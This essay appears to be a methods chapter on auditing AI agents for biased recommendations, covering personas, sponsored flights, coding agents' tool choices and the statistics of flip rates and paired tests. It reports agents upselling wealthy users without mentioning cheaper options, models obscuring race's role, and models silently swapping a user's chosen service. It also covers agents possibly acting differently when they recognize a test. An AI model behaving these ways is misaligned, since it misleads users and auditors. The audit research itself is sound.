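A strict rule would require the persona to make no difference. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) applies this rule to demographic labels, so that a person should receive the same distribution of recommendations whatever their label. This is reasonable for race when someone buys an office lamp, but it would be harmful for facts that change what a person needs.

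A user's health should affect which insurance plan an agent recommends. Suppose one plan costs $200 a month and has a $6,000 deductible, the amount the patient pays before the insurer starts paying. Another costs $400 a month and has a $1,000 deductible, and both cover everything above the deductible. A healthy person with $500 of medical bills would pay $2,900 in a year under the first plan and $5,300 under the second. A chronically ill person with $10,000 of bills would pay $8,400 under the first and $5,800 under the second. An agent that recommended the same plan to both would serve one of them badly.

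Agents sometimes adapt too little to the user. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences and found that they often recalled a preference correctly but did not act on it, especially when it concerned health. In an insurance audit, finding no difference between an agent's choices for healthy and ill users would therefore be a warning sign.

Wealth is harder to classify. One reason to consider it is that $100 means less to a rich traveler than to someone waiting for payday, so the rich traveler is more likely to want a direct flight at a higher price. A good human travel agent would probably notice this. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that an agent told only to "buy me headphones" lacks the context to shop intelligently, so personalization requires a persona. Personalization can also benefit struggling users, as it did when the profile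 led agents to recommend cheaper flights.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* applies this argument to a test in which the system prompt encouraged models to favor sponsoring airlines. Users who seemed to have higher incomes got the expensive sponsored flight 64.1 percent of the time, compared with 48.6 percent for others. The blog suggests this could make sense, since wealthier travelers may be more willing to pay extra for a preferred airline. But the sponsorship is a reason for suspicion, because it gives the agent a commercial motive in addition to the user's comfort. Ryan Liu, a Princeton researcher who studied chatbots with such conflicts of interest, told Yashee in *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict between users and AI* that low-income users generally got better deals, though some models and settings reversed the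 pattern.

Being able to pay for something is weak evidence of wanting it. Some wealthy people are frugal, and a business traveler may be spending an employer's money. In insurance, wealth can even be a reason to choose the cheaper plan, because a person with large savings can more easily pay an unexpected $6,000 bill. But the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* tended to recommend lower deductibles and more comprehensive coverage to wealthier users.

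Tailoring recommendations to a user's wealth can also deprive poorer users of good options. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) had models recommend universities to people described as belonging to different economic classes. Mistral's recommendations had a 41 percent lower reputation score for "low-class" profiles than for "high-class" ones. Many universities offer scholarships, so a model that leaves out the prestigious ones may exclude some that the student could afford. A wrong guess about wealth would probably lead a rich person to pay more for a flight, but here it could leave a student with little money with a worse education.

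### Asking for the cheapest option

The arguments for tailoring recommendations to a user's wealth no longer apply when the user asks for the cheapest flight, because willingness to pay for comfort is then irrelevant. Given the same catalog and this same request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to financially struggling users. This difference is skew under any baseline based on the user's stated goal.

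For the same request, GPT-5's gap was $21 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $20. Claude had the largest overall gap, at $198, but nearly passed the test with the clearest right answer. If its four kinds of request counted equally toward the overall gap, and the price limit left almost no gap, the open and quality requests must have averaged a gap of about $385. Most of Claude's difference therefore came from requests where tailoring is at least debatable, while Gemini's persisted even when the right answer was clear.

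Stating a price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This was partly because an agent that obeys a $200 limit when the cheapest fare is $91 can't recommend flights more than $109 apart in price.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford. Alternatively, personal information may distract the agent from the request. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that models assigned much more attention to stored facts about the user than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Attention measures how heavily a model weights each part of its input, but it does not prove that those parts changed the answer. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) also found that irrelevant memories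 interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants.

In most cases, the agents recommended the more expensive flight to the wealthy user without saying that a cheaper one existed, so the user could not easily notice the substitution.

### Permission to use a fact

A second objection to tailoring comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that a flow of information is appropriate only if it fits the setting in which the person shared it. An agent that reads about a retirement account while sorting email, then uses that information to choose a flight, violates this principle even if the traveler enjoys the better seat. Niloofar Mireshghallah, who co-wrote *Et Tu, Brute?*, told Science X in *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that access to her inbox should not give an assistant permission to override her spending priorities.

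On this view, a model has more reason to consider a persona the user states than one it infers. A student who adds "keep in mind, I am Black" to a question about universities is probably asking the chatbot to take their race into account, while one who mentions a volunteer group that serves Black communities may only be describing an interest. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models adjusted their recommendations in both cases, and that when users asked whether race had played a part, the models' answers obscured its influence.

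An agent can use a fact about the user badly even when the user has invited it to personalize. When users stated their race, the neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 percent of the Black population of the three cities in the study, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. Llama recommended only a few places to a large and varied population.

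Personal information that an assistant has permission to use can also be irrelevant to the request. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalized assistants, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery. The user may have shared this interest freely, but it has no bearing on the choice of hotel and could be embarrassing in front of others.

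A persona that the user chooses to provide can hurt them if the agent's conversation with a seller reveals how much they would pay. Alavi and Nozari had a buying agent shop for headphones on behalf of six invented people, from a graduate student to an audiophile. They assigned each person a maximum price between $50 and $500, but gave the agent only the person's description. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the maximum price. On average, its estimate rose by $1.00 for every dollar increase in the true maximum. When the agent instead had a secret numerical budget and no description, the estimate rose by only $0.21 per dollar.

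Removing phrases about the buyer's occupation, lifestyle and finances from the conversation had little effect, and the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. The agent's questions still revealed enough for the estimate, such as whether it raised concerns about a $40 difference or asked about audio formats. Alavi and Nozari used Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role, so the buyer may have been easier to read than it would be for a different model. A seller that could make such estimates might raise its prices for some buyers, which an audit with a fixed catalog cannot detect.

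## Sampling many open-ended tasks

Most of the experiments so far gave the agent a page, list or catalog to choose from. A programmer who tells a coding agent to "add authentication" (a way for people to sign in to an app) supplies no such list. The agent recalls candidates from its training and may search the web for more. It might then install a free library, connect a paid service, or write the sign-in code itself. An auditor can't reorder these options or swap their names, because they are unknown until the agent acts. Instead, the auditor can give the agent many such tasks and record what it builds.

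Giving models a list of options would change their answers. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had seven models write code for 145 small programming jobs and recorded which providers' services the code used. They then gave the same models lists of those providers and asked them to rank the providers by preference. The rankings matched actual use to a statistically significant degree in only 8.1 percent of cases. Significance is hard to reach with short lists, so some of the other rankings may have matched weakly. But GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 18 different providers first across 30 kinds of job, while only 11 different providers were the most used in its code.

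### The steps of a sampling audit

Ong and Vikati (2026) audited Anthropic's coding agent this way in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They published the study through Amplifying, which sells services to makers of developer tools who want agents to find and use their products.

To create the audit's tasks, Ong and Vikati paired 20 categories of tool, from databases to payments, with four newly created projects: a project-management app, a Python data-processing service, a browser-based invoicing app, and a command-line tool. Some categories don't suit every project, which left 54 combinations.

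They then wrote five requests per category without naming any product, such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". Each of three Claude models received every request three times, for a total of 54 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 2,430 responses. They reset the project after every run so that code from one answer could not influence the next.

A separate Claude Code agent then read each response and tried to label it with the main tool. It succeeded for 2,073 responses, or 85.3 percent. The last step was to count the labels in each category.

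The most common label was custom code, with 252 picks, or 12 percent. When asked for feature flags (switches that turn parts of an app on or off for chosen users), the agent wrote its own system in 55 of 80 labelled responses. In the Python project, it wrote its own authentication every time. Counting only vendors would have missed this preference. When the agent chose a product, it often chose the same one. It picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 152 of 162 labelled responses, and Stripe for payments in 64 of 70.

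Repeated runs show how stable such choices are. With the same model, request and project, all three runs produced the same tool 73 percent of the time. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) instead tests seven combinations of model and software on 161 buying scenarios, each phrased six ways, with one run per combination and phrasing. This covers far more situations, but when two phrasings get different answers, the difference could be due to either the wording or chance. The tracker also records what the models recommend, which may differ from what they would build.

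### What seven older models built

*The Invisible Hand* is an early study on a much larger scale. It tested seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 17,014 prompts. The prompts covered 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. The models returned code in a single reply rather than working inside a project as an agent does. Of the 610,715 replies, 591,083 contained code that the researchers could analyze.

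Only 145 of the prompts, roughly five per scenario, asked for new code. The others included existing code for the model to change, so most of these replies don't concern open-ended choices. Each model answered each of the 145 prompts 20 times, and the findings about which providers the models favor rest on those roughly 20,000 replies.

For new code, Google was the most common provider in 27 to 43 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. In speech recognition, the seven models together used Google's services in more than 78 percent of replies, and DeepSeek-V2.5 did so in 98.6 percent. In cloud hosting, Amazon's share of the code was above 30 percent and Microsoft Azure's was only 2 percent, although a market report put their shares of the cloud market at 32 and 23 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that market share alone can't explain which providers the models use.

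The wording of the prompts complicates this comparison. They asked for code that "uses open-source services", but neither Amazon's cloud nor Microsoft's is open source, so commercial cloud sales are a questionable baseline. The prompts also asked for Python, and the researchers acknowledge that Microsoft's customers may work more in other languages, such as C#.

### The Gini index and its blind spot

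Zhang and colleagues summarized each model's preferences with the Gini index, the measure of concentration that Żatuchin applied to brand recommendations. With the providers sorted from least to most used, it is

GI = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the number of replies that use provider *i*, and *n* is the number of providers that appear in the replies. The median across models and scenarios was 0.80.

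When a model uses only one provider, the formula gives an index of 0, the score for perfect equality, because *n* is 1 and the factor in brackets is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The study's appendix instead states that the index reaches its maximum of 1 in this case.

The table shows the problem for 100 replies in a field with five providers. The middle column uses the study's definition of *n* for these replies alone, and the last column counts all five providers, whether or not they appear in the replies.

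| Replies per provider | Index, counting providers that appear | Index, counting all five |
|---|---|---|
| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 99, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The index in the middle column falls from 0.76 to 0 as the leading provider's share rises to 100%. With a fixed list of n providers, the index can't reach 1 because its maximum is 1 − 1/n.

The researchers seem to have avoided the worst of this by counting the providers used by all seven models together. DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 0.94 in speech recognition, which is possible only if *n* is at least 16. But a model gave only about 100 replies in a typical scenario, and 98.6 percent of DeepSeek's used Google, so it almost certainly did not use 16 providers itself. The drawback of pooling is that each model's score depends on the other models in the study. Adding an eighth model that used three obscure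 services would raise the scores of the first seven, even though their code had not changed. An auditor can avoid both problems by fixing the list of providers before the first run and reporting the most-used provider's share alongside the index.

A high score also doesn't mean that a company benefits. GPT-4o scored 0.85 in the email scenario because 80.4 percent of its code used SMTP, a standard protocol for sending email that no single company owns.

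### Replacing a service the user had chosen

*The Invisible Hand* began when one of its authors asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that recognized spoken commands with Dragonfly, an open-source framework. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same request, added the missing lines and kept Dragonfly.

The researchers gave the models code that used a particular service and asked them to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused lines. The models switched to another provider in 11,582 of 571,057 replies, or about 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9 percent, while DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 had the lowest, at 1.4 percent. Replacements were most common in debugging and translation and least common, at 0.3 percent, in adding tests or features. Users may not notice the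 change. In a study with 50 participants, 87 percent of votes accepted replies in which the model had replaced the service.

Google's services were the most common replacement, at 14.9 percent of cases, and Microsoft's were replaced most often, at 11.5 percent. Microsoft's figure is a share of all replacements, so it depends partly on how many of the original programs used Microsoft. A rate per provider avoids this problem. The models replaced Vercel, a web-hosting company, in 16 percent of the programs that used it, but they did not replace Twilio or MongoDB in any of the more than 4,000 replies for each.

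### Different agents, same request

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, on the same 60 requests in five projects. With three runs each, the study collected 1,470 responses and labelled 1,452. The agents had the same top choice in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Custom code made up 33 percent of Claude Code's picks and 28 percent of Codex's.

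Two of the differences involved tools owned by the agents' developers. Codex chose Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI had bought, in 27 percent of 75 responses, while Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63 percent of 30 responses, compared with 13 percent for Codex.

Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a larger comparison by a company called Armature. Armature wrote 1,163 requests in the styles of four kinds of user, from beginners who describe a symptom to corporate engineers who mention compliance, and gave them to Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All three agents picked the same vendor in only 42 percent of cases. For a voice feature, Claude Code favored Twilio, Codex favored OpenAI's own Realtime API, and Cursor favored Vapi.

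The 42 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often each agent makes the same choice when rerun. In Ong and Vikati's study, three runs of one model produced the same tool only 73 percent of the time, so three agents would sometimes disagree even if they had identical preferences. The two studies used different tasks, so the 73 percent is only a rough baseline. Armature could provide a better one by running each agent three times on the requests from its own study.

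The comparison also shows why an audit should record what an agent builds rather than which names it mentions. According to Pinggy, PayPal was mentioned in 139 sessions and chosen in none, while Netlify was mentioned in 152 and chosen in six.

Armature and Amplifying both have a commercial interest in these results. Armature sells "growth services" to tool vendors and presents the research as part of its work on influencing agents' choices. Amplifying offers to measure when agents choose a client's product and to supply "prioritized playbooks". Both firms gain if vendors believe that agents' choices matter and can be changed, though neither has an obvious reason to favor Stripe over PayPal. Ong and Vikati published their prompts, raw responses and labels, so others can repeat the count. Armature ran 16,893 sessions and kept 5,292 for its published dataset, so how it selected those sessions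 matters as much as the sample size.

### Requests that real users might not make

An audit's totals depend on the tasks the auditor chose. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in about 14 percent of its labelled responses in the first Amplifying study and in 33 percent in the second. The agent and the model were the same, but the second study asked about other categories, such as access permissions, where 81 percent of the picks were custom code. Neither total is an estimate of how often developers using Claude Code end up with custom code, because that depends on how often they ask for each kind of feature.

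The same applies to the 2 percent replacement rate in *The Invisible Hand*. The researchers chose their coding tasks with the help of a survey of 39 developers. Of these, 95 percent had asked a model to write new code, but only 28 percent had asked for a translation. An auditor who wanted the rate for ordinary users would have to weight each task by how often people request it.

Real conversations also last longer than most audits. *SWE-chat*, a collection of 6,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, contains more than 63,000 user prompts, or about ten per session. A developer may mention a budget or reject a paid service several messages into a session, whereas Ong and Vikati's agent was given a single sentence. The sessions also differ in how much the user delegates. Agents wrote nearly all the committed code in 41 percent of them, and people wrote all of it in 23 percent.

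Auditors could draw requests from such a collection instead of inventing them, after removing product names. The sample would still overrepresent people who work in public. Armature instead had a Gemini model play the user and answer the agent's questions. This makes sessions longer but adds another influence on the agent's choice. For example, when the simulated user objected to the cost of file storage, agents chose Cloudflare's service more often.

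The language of the request matters too. In a later study, Amplifying asked the same questions in English and Chinese and got different choices.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

A program that counts tools needs rules for deciding what the agent chose, and reasonable rules can give different results. In an example from Ong and Vikati's report, the user asks for a database and the agent sets up PostgreSQL with Drizzle, a library for accessing databases. The label is "Drizzle", although PostgreSQL is the database. In Armature's results, Neon ranks first among databases, with 66 percent. Neon sells hosted PostgreSQL, so two audits of the same code could report different winners if one labels the underlying software and the other labels the vendor.

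Ong and Vikati checked 50 labels by hand and found about 85 percent of them correct. They also reviewed 50 responses labelled as custom code, and about 80 percent clearly were. At that rate, roughly 200 of the 252 responses with that label were actually custom code. Claude Code labelled its own answers, so any errors might also be skewed in one direction, which a larger sample would not correct.

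Zhang and colleagues labeled the code mainly by the library names and web addresses in it, with GPT-4o as a fallback. Two of the researchers checked 10,000 labels, spending about 70 hours each, and found no errors. But a correct label can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In one example, a user asks GPT-3.5-Turbo to add translation to a program that speaks its replies through a Microsoft service. The model returns only a short translation function that uses Google. The study counts this as replacing Microsoft, but the function may be an addition to the existing program.

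In another example, GPT-4o removes a call to a Google image-analysis service from a program that compresses pictures. A human developer might have removed the call too, because the program used the service only to score a dominant color in the image, then set the compression quality from that score, overriding the quality setting passed to the function.

Missing labels can matter more than wrong ones. Of the 357 responses that Ong and Vikati could not label, 136 asked the user a question and 68 requested permission, so the choice in those responses was not observed. The table shows, in percent, the favorite's share of labelled responses and the lowest and highest shares it could have had if every unlabelled response had ended in a single choice.

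| Category | Favorite | Share of labelled responses | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94 | 84 | 94 |
| Payments | Stripe | 91 | 71 | 93 |
| Feature flags | Custom code | 69 | 41 | 81 |
| Background jobs | BullMQ | 25 | 16 | 54 |

GitHub Actions dominates its category whatever the missing responses would have been. The preference for custom feature flags is less certain, because 55 of the 135 responses have no label. The study's published range for the share choosing custom flags, 58 to 78 percent, accounts only for sampling error.

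One table in the report seems to give the wrong kind of percentage. It lists pnpm, a package manager, at 100 percent for all three models, although pnpm made up only 56 percent of the labelled picks. The table's entries match the share of responses that received a label.

Unlabelled replies can also distort comparisons between models. In *The Invisible Hand*, 82 percent of the replies without usable code came from Qwen-Plus, and content filters accounted for most such replies overall. If the filters blocked some scenarios more than others, Qwen-Plus's totals cover a different mix of tasks than the other models' totals.

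### When the model recognizes a test

An agent may choose differently if its input suggests that nobody will use the result. The prompts in *The Invisible Hand* are easy to recognize as artificial, since they ask for code to "perform the Voice Command for Smart Home scenario of the Speech Recognition task". Ong and Vikati's requests sound more natural, but their projects were new and had no customers or existing subscriptions.

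Test recognition could inflate the share of custom code, because an agent that thinks a project is an exercise has less reason to connect a paid service, which would need an account, or to worry about who will maintain its code. It could also lower that share if the agent chooses a well-known product because it looks like the expected answer. Neither study measured test recognition or listed it as a limitation.

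A controlled comparison would be more informative than a search of the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, because an agent can recognize a test without writing so. The auditor could place the same requests in a copy of a working project, with its history and open bug reports, and in an empty project that uses the same framework. A difference in the choices would show that realism matters, though the agent might be using the extra information about the project rather than reacting to the absence of a test. The auditor could isolate the effect of believing the task is a test more directly by adding a sentence that says the task is part of a benchmark to some copies of each request, and a control sentence of similar length to the others.

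### Concentration without a cause

A large sample can show that an agent's choices are concentrated. Ong and Vikati's results leave little doubt that Claude Code overwhelmingly chose GitHub Actions in projects like theirs, but they don't show why. The agent may have learned the name from frequent examples, judged the product to be better, or noticed that the code was already on GitHub. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of its frequency in the training data.

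The difficulty remains even when the differences between models follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, released in 2019, as the database access library for the project-management app in 79 percent of its labelled picks. Claude Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, released in 2022. Ong and Vikati suggest that newer training data leads models to choose newer tools. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their fine-tuning and capability, and each had at most 15 responses in this comparison.

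Ong goes further in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, naming five forces that consistently shape such choices, including training data and vendor influence. The evidence cited includes the same number of runs. The runs do support the claim that the project affects the choice. Given the same requests, the agent always recommended Vercel for deploying the two web apps but usually recommended Railway for the Python service. But the projects differed in many ways at once, so this comparison can't identify which feature mattered. No run varied the training data or a vendor's efforts to influence the model.

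Codex's preference for Statsig and Claude Code's for Bun may reflect each developer favoring products it acquired, but Amplifying notes that the amount of documentation or the mix of training data could produce the same pattern. An auditor could test the ownership explanation by giving the same requests to models released before the acquisitions. If those models already favored the same tools, the acquisitions could not have caused the preferences.

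Changing one detail of the request can identify a cause, even in a large sample. Zhang and colleagues did this with a subset of their prompts, chosen to include many that had led to replacements. When they named the user's existing service and told the models to keep it, the replacement rate fell by about 20 percentage points on average. When they asked for an answer "from a fair and objective perspective", the rate rose in all seven models.

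## Telling skew from random variation

If an auditor changes a brand name and the agent then buys a different lamp, the new name may have caused the switch, or the agent might have switched anyway, since its choices vary from run to run. The flip rate is the share of paired prompts on which the agent's decision differs. To interpret it, the auditor needs the instability floor, which is the flip rate when nothing changes between runs.

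Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this floor with FairMedAgent, their software for auditing clinical agents. They ran an agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, keeping the wording identical. In every run the agent made six yes-or-no decisions, including whether to admit the patient and whether to prescribe an opioid. Ten runs of a case form 45 pairs, so comparing each of the six decisions within every pair gives 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases. The decisions differed in 374 of these comparisons, or 8.7 percent.

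The floor depended heavily on the decision. Repeated runs of the same case disagreed about intensive care in 2.2 percent of comparisons, and about whether a controlled drug called for caution in 17.9 percent. The prompt gave no criteria for caution, so some of that disagreement may come from the vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the entire floor came from the other 21.

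The agent above ran on a model that identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5. Across five other models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 percent for Qwen3 4B to 23.7 percent for Phi-3 Mini. These two were the smallest models of known size in the group, so size does not reliably predict the floor, and an auditor has to measure it for the agent under study.

The floor must also come from the same kind of comparison as the flip rate. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. For most models they set a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable if the service honors it. When they reran an unchanged prompt with a new seed, Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1 percent of pairs. When they changed the patient but kept the seed,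 the figure was 7.6 percent. Comparing these two figures would make it seem that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When they changed both the patient and the seed, the figure was 18.8 percent, close to the 17.1 percent floor.

### Making the agent more consistent

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this on the four models they ran on their own computer. The floor disappeared in three of them and fell from 23.8 to 2.7 percent in Phi-3 Mini. gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a commercial service, still gave conflicting answers in 2.4 percent of comparisons, down from 10.0 percent at a temperature of 1.

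Some variation remains on such services because they process many users' requests together. The mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these differences have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct texts in about 24 percent of exact repeats at temperature zero. Different texts can still end in the same purchase, so decisions may vary less often than this.

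A lower temperature also changes the agent under study. Suppose a single token determines which of two lamps the agent buys, and the model gives one lamp a probability of 51 percent. At a temperature of 1, the agent buys that lamp about half the time. At a temperature of zero, it always buys that lamp, but a cue that lowers the probability to 49 percent makes it always buy the other. If users run the agent at a higher temperature, the audit should too.

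Running the agent several times and taking the majority decision can also reduce the floor. With five runs per vote, the main model's floor fell from 8.7 to 5.3 percent. Voting works well when the agent already leans strongly one way. If the agent says yes 90 percent of the time, two single runs disagree 18 percent of the time, while two five-run majorities disagree less than 2 percent of the time. If it says yes half the time, voting does not reduce disagreement. An audit that uses voting also measures the agent's majority decisions, but people may use the agent without voting.

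### Why the flip rate misses small effects

Suppose the agent buys a lamp with probability p₀ under the original input and p₁ under the altered one. With one run of each, the decisions differ if the agent buys the lamp only in the original run or only in the altered run:

flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

Two runs of the original input differ with probability f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀), which is its instability floor. The altered input has a floor of its own, f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁). The average of the two is

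½(f₀ + f₁) = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

Subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is (p₁ − p₀)². Therefore

flip rate = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²

The effect enters only as a square, so small effects nearly vanish. If a best-seller badge raises the lamp's chance of purchase from 0.5 to 0.6, the flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. The floor of the original page is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, also 0.50. The badge adds ten purchases in every hundred, but an auditor who compares the flip rate with this floor will not detect the effect.

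Measuring both floors helps only slightly. The flip rate exceeds their average of 0.49 by one percentage point, and an auditor would need about 39,000 pairs of each kind to detect that difference reliably. If the badge instead raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the flip rate would be 0.46, below the original page's floor of 0.48.

A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored a change. In the larger of Young and Matthews's two studies, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the same case unchanged, and the median difference was half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula gives the same excess if the probability of a yes typically shifts by about seven percentage points per case, since 0.07² is roughly 0.005. Chance could also produce an excess that small.

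### Counting the direction of each flip

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, accounts for the direction of the changes, which a flip rate discards. The table shows the results an auditor would expect from the badge experiment with 400 different shopping tasks and one run of each version of a task.

| | Buys the lamp with the badge | Does not buy it with the badge |
|---|---|---|
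| Buys it without the badge | 120 | 80 |
| Does not buy it without the badge | 120 | 80 |

The test ignores the 200 tasks in which both runs gave the same decision. In the other 200, the badge version won the lamp 120 purchases and lost it 80. If the badge had no effect, each of these flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8

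Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.5 percent of the time. The flip rate, which is 50 percent here, does not show the effect.

With few flips, the choice among versions of the test matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact version, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version has considerably less power to detect real effects than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed when there is no effect, and researchers conventionally report an effect if it is below 0.05. If five flips all favor the badge, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.063 and the mid-p version 0.031, so researchers would report an effect only if they used the mid-p version.

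Effects in opposite directions can still cancel. A badge might help headphones and hurt lamps, leaving as many flips toward the badge as away from it. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this using probabilities from their main model. The table gives the percentage of simulated audits in which the exact test found a difference.

| Cases | No effect | 10 points higher in every case | 10 points higher in half, 10 lower in half |
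|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 44.2 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 94.4 | 5.2 |

With 300 cases, the test almost always detected the uniform effect and almost never detected the mixed one, although their flip rates were nearly identical, at 12.2 and 11.7 percent. To find a mixed effect, the auditor can test headphones and lamps separately or run both versions of each task many times. A flip rate above the two floors can also reveal a mixed effect, because squared effects don't cancel, but only in a very large sample.

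### Repeated runs of the same task

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is why the example used 400 different tasks. Auditors often write a few prompts and run each one many times, because rerunning a prompt takes less work than writing a new one. Runs of the same prompt share its peculiarities, so they are not independent.

Suppose an agent chooses brand A 90 percent of the time for half of all possible prompts and 10 percent of the time for the rest. Its overall share for brand A is 50 percent. An auditor draws ten prompts at random and runs each 100 times. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The real margin is about 25 points, because the result depends heavily on which ten prompts are drawn. A sample with seven prompts of the first kind is not unusual, and it would give brand A about 66 percent.

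The design effect measures this loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between prompts. In the example ρ is 0.64, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.64, or about 64, and the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 16 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that treating every row of one of its measurements as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

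Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and the highest was 31.5.

Whether clustering matters depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated completions may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but they are not like answers from different people. A thousand runs can establish how often an agent buys the Fitbit on one page, but they provide little evidence of how it shops for watches in general.

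It also depends on what varies within each task. For the badge, the relevant correlation is in the difference between the two versions. If the badge adds ten points in every task, the agent can like the lamp more in some tasks than in others without affecting the result, because subtracting one version from the other removes those preferences. The ACES experiments benefit from this because they shuffled positions within each product category. Their nearly 4,000 choices per model are strong evidence about the effect of position in the eight categories tested, but those categories are a small sample of what a store sells.

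Auditors can correct the margin of error in two ways. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using paired differences and clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead resamples whole groups. It draws prompts at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result from all the runs of each prompt drawn. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results forms the confidence interval.

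Having few tasks also limits what a test can detect. Young and Matthews's larger study included the six cases from their smaller one and treated each case as one observation. If a model has no real preference and is equally likely to favor either patient in each case, it has a 2 in 64 chance, or 3.1 percent, of favoring the same patient in all six. That is the smallest p-value this test can give with six cases. The study compared seven patient identities with White men, so even unanimous results from these six cases could not remain statistically significant after a correction for seven comparisons.

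### Many brands, many models

That correction is needed because false findings accumulate. An auditor who tests five brands on twelve models makes 60 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, these produce 60 × 0.05 = 3 false findings on average, even if no model favors any brand. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives this calculation for 60 comparisons.

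The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent but misses many real effects. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among reported findings. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank *k* a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold, and reports that result and every result before it.

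The table applies this to ten invented brand comparisons.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.2 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Rank 4 is the last to pass, so the auditor reports four brands, including the one at rank 2 that missed its own threshold. The auditor would report five brands without any correction and only one with Bonferroni.

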